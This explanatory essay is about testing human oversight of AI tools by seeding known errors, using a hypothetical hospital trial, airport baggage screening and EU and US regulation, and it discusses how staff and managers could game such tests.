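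Users may also recognise a seeded error only because it looks artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one in six projected images looks artificial. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small. The paper estimates that without the badly aligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of fictional threats instead of 11.7%.

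The airport's data had a larger gap. The system did not record false alarms in a usable form, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Northfield avoids this by including three old cases that the tool got right for every one it got wrong. Each doctor sees 25 wrong outputs and 75 correct ones among about 2,500 ordinary X-rays, so recognising an old case doesn't reveal that the tool's answer was wrong.

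### Could a seeded error hurt someone?

Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether an organisation's staff notice them. In one example, a doctor has to spot that an insulin pump has proposed an unsuitable dose. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

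Airports run such tests in live use, but missing a test item there is less dangerous, because a screener who misses a picture of a bomb hasn't let a real one through. If a hospital attached a false "no tumour" to a current patient's X-ray and the correction failed to arrive, the patient could go untreated. Northfield instead uses archived X-rays of people whose diagnosis is known and whose treatment is over. It labels the X-rays with invented names and keeps the decisions out of all medical records.

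This removes the danger to the patients in the images, but it still takes doctors' time away from other patients. If each old case takes three minutes, 80 doctors will spend 400 hours on them. Northfield also owes the doctors honesty, so it tells them that the tests exist and roughly how many to expect, but not which cases they are. It waits until the end of the trial to reveal their mistakes, because immediate feedback would train both groups. Airports can't delay feedback because they have to clear the real bag.

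Seeding errors in advice to customers is harder to justify. A bank that gave someone false advice about her pension to see whether she noticed would be deceiving her about her own money, even if it corrected the advice a minute later. It is better to test volunteers on made-up cases. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a similar study in which 457 clinicians judged cases of respiratory failure with and without help from an AI model. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, though people who know they are in a study may be more careful than they are at work.

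### Reading the result

After three months, Northfield has these figures. Reliability is 90% with both screens, because the tool has not changed.

| Measure | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 56% | 65% |
| Correct outputs rejected per 1,000 uses | 135 | 81 |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 uses | 56 | 65 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 80.9% | 85.4% |

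A manager could call this a success by pointing to accuracy or a failure by pointing to accepted errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an organisation could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. Northfield therefore wrote down its rules before the trial began.

| Finding | Response |
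|---|---|
| Accepted errors per use rise | Do not count the change as a success; add a safeguard or withdraw it |
| The data can't rule out a rise of five accepted errors per 1,000 uses | Extend the trial |
| Doctors reject more than 10% of correct outputs | Find out why and test a remedy |
| Trust scores change but acceptance does not | Make no claim about safety or use |

The second rule matters because a trial that is too small will usually find no significant harm. Without the rule, Northfield could pass any screen by testing it on a handful of doctors.

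Accepted errors rose by nine per 1,000 uses (plausible range about three to 15), so the new screen fails the first rule. But keeping the old screen is not a safe default, because doctors using it reject 15% of correct outputs, which fails the third rule. Over 1,000 uses, the new screen leads doctors to accept 54 more correct outputs and nine more wrong ones, so it does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong output is over six times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

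A rule that automatically banned the new screen would therefore be too strict. The first rule is better understood as a limit on what Northfield may claim. Northfield can adopt the screen for its accuracy, but it can't tell a regulator that its doctors catch the tool's mistakes as well as before.

The next step is to separate the errors by type. If a doctor accepts a false "no tumour", the patient may die, while accepting a false alarm usually means an unnecessary scan. If most of the nine extra errors are missed tumours, Northfield could show explanations only when the tool recommends further investigation, or send a share of the "no tumour" cases to a second doctor, though it would need to test either change separately.

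### How people could game the figures

Once a hospital's reputation depends on accepted errors per use, its managers have a reason to increase the number of uses. Suppose the tool leads to 65 accepted errors in 1,000 uses, and the hospital adds 500 easy X-rays that the tool and the doctors always read correctly. The rate falls to 43 per 1,000, even though the doctors are no more careful than before. Northfield can prevent this by fixing the mix of cases in advance and reporting easy and hard cases separately.

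Managers could also choose seeded errors that are easy to spot. Tests become easier as people get used to them, even when nobody intends to cheat. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the share of fictional threats caught rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

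Punishing people for low scores gives them another reason to game the test. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results, and the EU requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. A doctor facing a penalty could protect herself by rejecting any AI output that looks doubtful. She would accept fewer wrong outputs, but the harm would show up only in how often she rejected correct ones.

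### Does testing make people more alert?

Seeded errors can change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Northfield's tool makes about 250 real mistakes per doctor in three months, so adding 25 seeded ones hardly matters. But if the tool were right 99% of the time, the seeded errors would double the number of mistakes each doctor saw. That could make doctors more alert, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

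Airports welcome this effect, since keeping screeners alert is part of the purpose. It doesn't spoil Northfield's comparison, because both groups see the same number of seeded errors. But the catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. A hospital that tested its doctors for three months, published the result and then stopped testing would be advertising vigilance that it no longer maintained.

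Testing can also give people false reassurance. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it contains no fictional threat. They conclude that airports still need covert tests with real objects. For the same reason, Northfield should keep auditing a random sample of real outputs.

### When the model changes

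An update can make all these results out of date, because the new version may make different mistakes. Suppose an update raises reliability from 90% to 91%. Doctors using the old screen will accept more errors per use than before if the share of errors they accept rises from 56% to above 62%, which could easily happen if the vendor advertises the update as a breakthrough. If reliability instead rises to 94%, that share would have to exceed 93%, so Northfield has much less to worry about.

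Northfield therefore records the version number with every output and takes a new reliability sample after each update. It also replaces its seeded errors with mistakes that the new version makes. It doesn't have the resources to run a full trial every time, so it continues to seed a few errors each month and repeats the trial only if the rate of wrong acceptance changes. Langer and colleagues say that nobody has settled how often to run such tests, or whether a change of staff should also trigger one.

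### Who should hold the data?

A vendor that knew which cases were seeded could tune the tool or the screen to them, and managers who knew could warn their staff. Northfield therefore gives the cases and the answer key to an outside body, which sends the vendor only a summary of the kinds of error that doctors accepted. Airports offer a precedent for this too. The defence technology company QinetiQ creates and manages the test pictures for cabin baggage in Britain, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. In the American system that Route Fifty described, results went to the aviation regulator every three months.

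Individual scores should probably go only to the doctors themselves, though an employer might object that it can't ignore a doctor who accepts nearly every error. With 25 tests each, some doctors will score badly by chance, so a low score is a reason for more tests rather than discipline.

Outside assessors will also need access to the tool, which vendors are often reluctant to give. The UK government points to a pilot by its AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, which created secure enclaves for evaluating AI. Such enclaves let an assessor test a system without the vendor disclosing confidential information.

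### What does the law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is a duty to make people aware. It sets no limit on how many errors overseers may accept. Awareness alone is weak protection. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the students who had only heard a warning still missed the first failure.

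Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a strict regulator could read as a demand for evidence. Langer and colleagues contrast a checklist audit, which could confirm that staff have received training and that the system has a stop button, with an empirical test, which would put wrong outputs in front of staff and count how many they caught. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor using it could approve oversight that doesn't work, while small firms may be unable to afford the test. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing only when the checklist result is unclear.

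None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the same law, employers no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support its development.

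Technical standards may cover more than awareness of automation bias. A draft European standard on human oversight, published in Germany as part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness and another headed "Testing for automation bias". Both clauses and the next topic start on the same page, so the draft can't describe the tests in much detail. The German consultation closed on 7 October 2026, and the final wording may differ.

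American medical device rules come closer to requiring tests of users. In human-factors validation, people like the intended users perform realistic tasks with a device while observers look for dangerous mistakes. In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) issued final guidance on what human-factors information manufacturers should submit. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), whether manufacturers need to submit test data depends on how long people have used the interface, how complex it is, and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

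Such a test could include wrong AI outputs, but it normally happens before a product goes on sale, and later changes may not lead to a new one. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the maker of a modified device can sometimes submit a rationale instead of new tests, with objective evidence that the device's safeguards still work. Mondaq describes a separate FDA policy that lets makers of AI devices agree on a plan for future changes and then update the software without a new application for each one. Patients can then benefit from improvements sooner, but a hospital shouldn't assume that anyone has tested its installed version with users.

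FDA also considers automation bias when it decides which decision-support software to regulate as a medical device. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, FDA's 2026 guidance moved this topic to the last of four criteria, which concerns whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. National Law Review reports that FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. These factors are sensible signs of risk, but they describe the software and the setting and don't measure how many errors doctors accept.

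No AI assurance program appears to have published in 2025 or 2026 its rates of wrong acceptance before and after a change. AESIA's guide explains how to provoke errors but reports no results from doing so. The closest public record is the airport study by Buser and colleagues, whose data end in June 2019 and cover people looking for weapons in bags without automated explosives detection.
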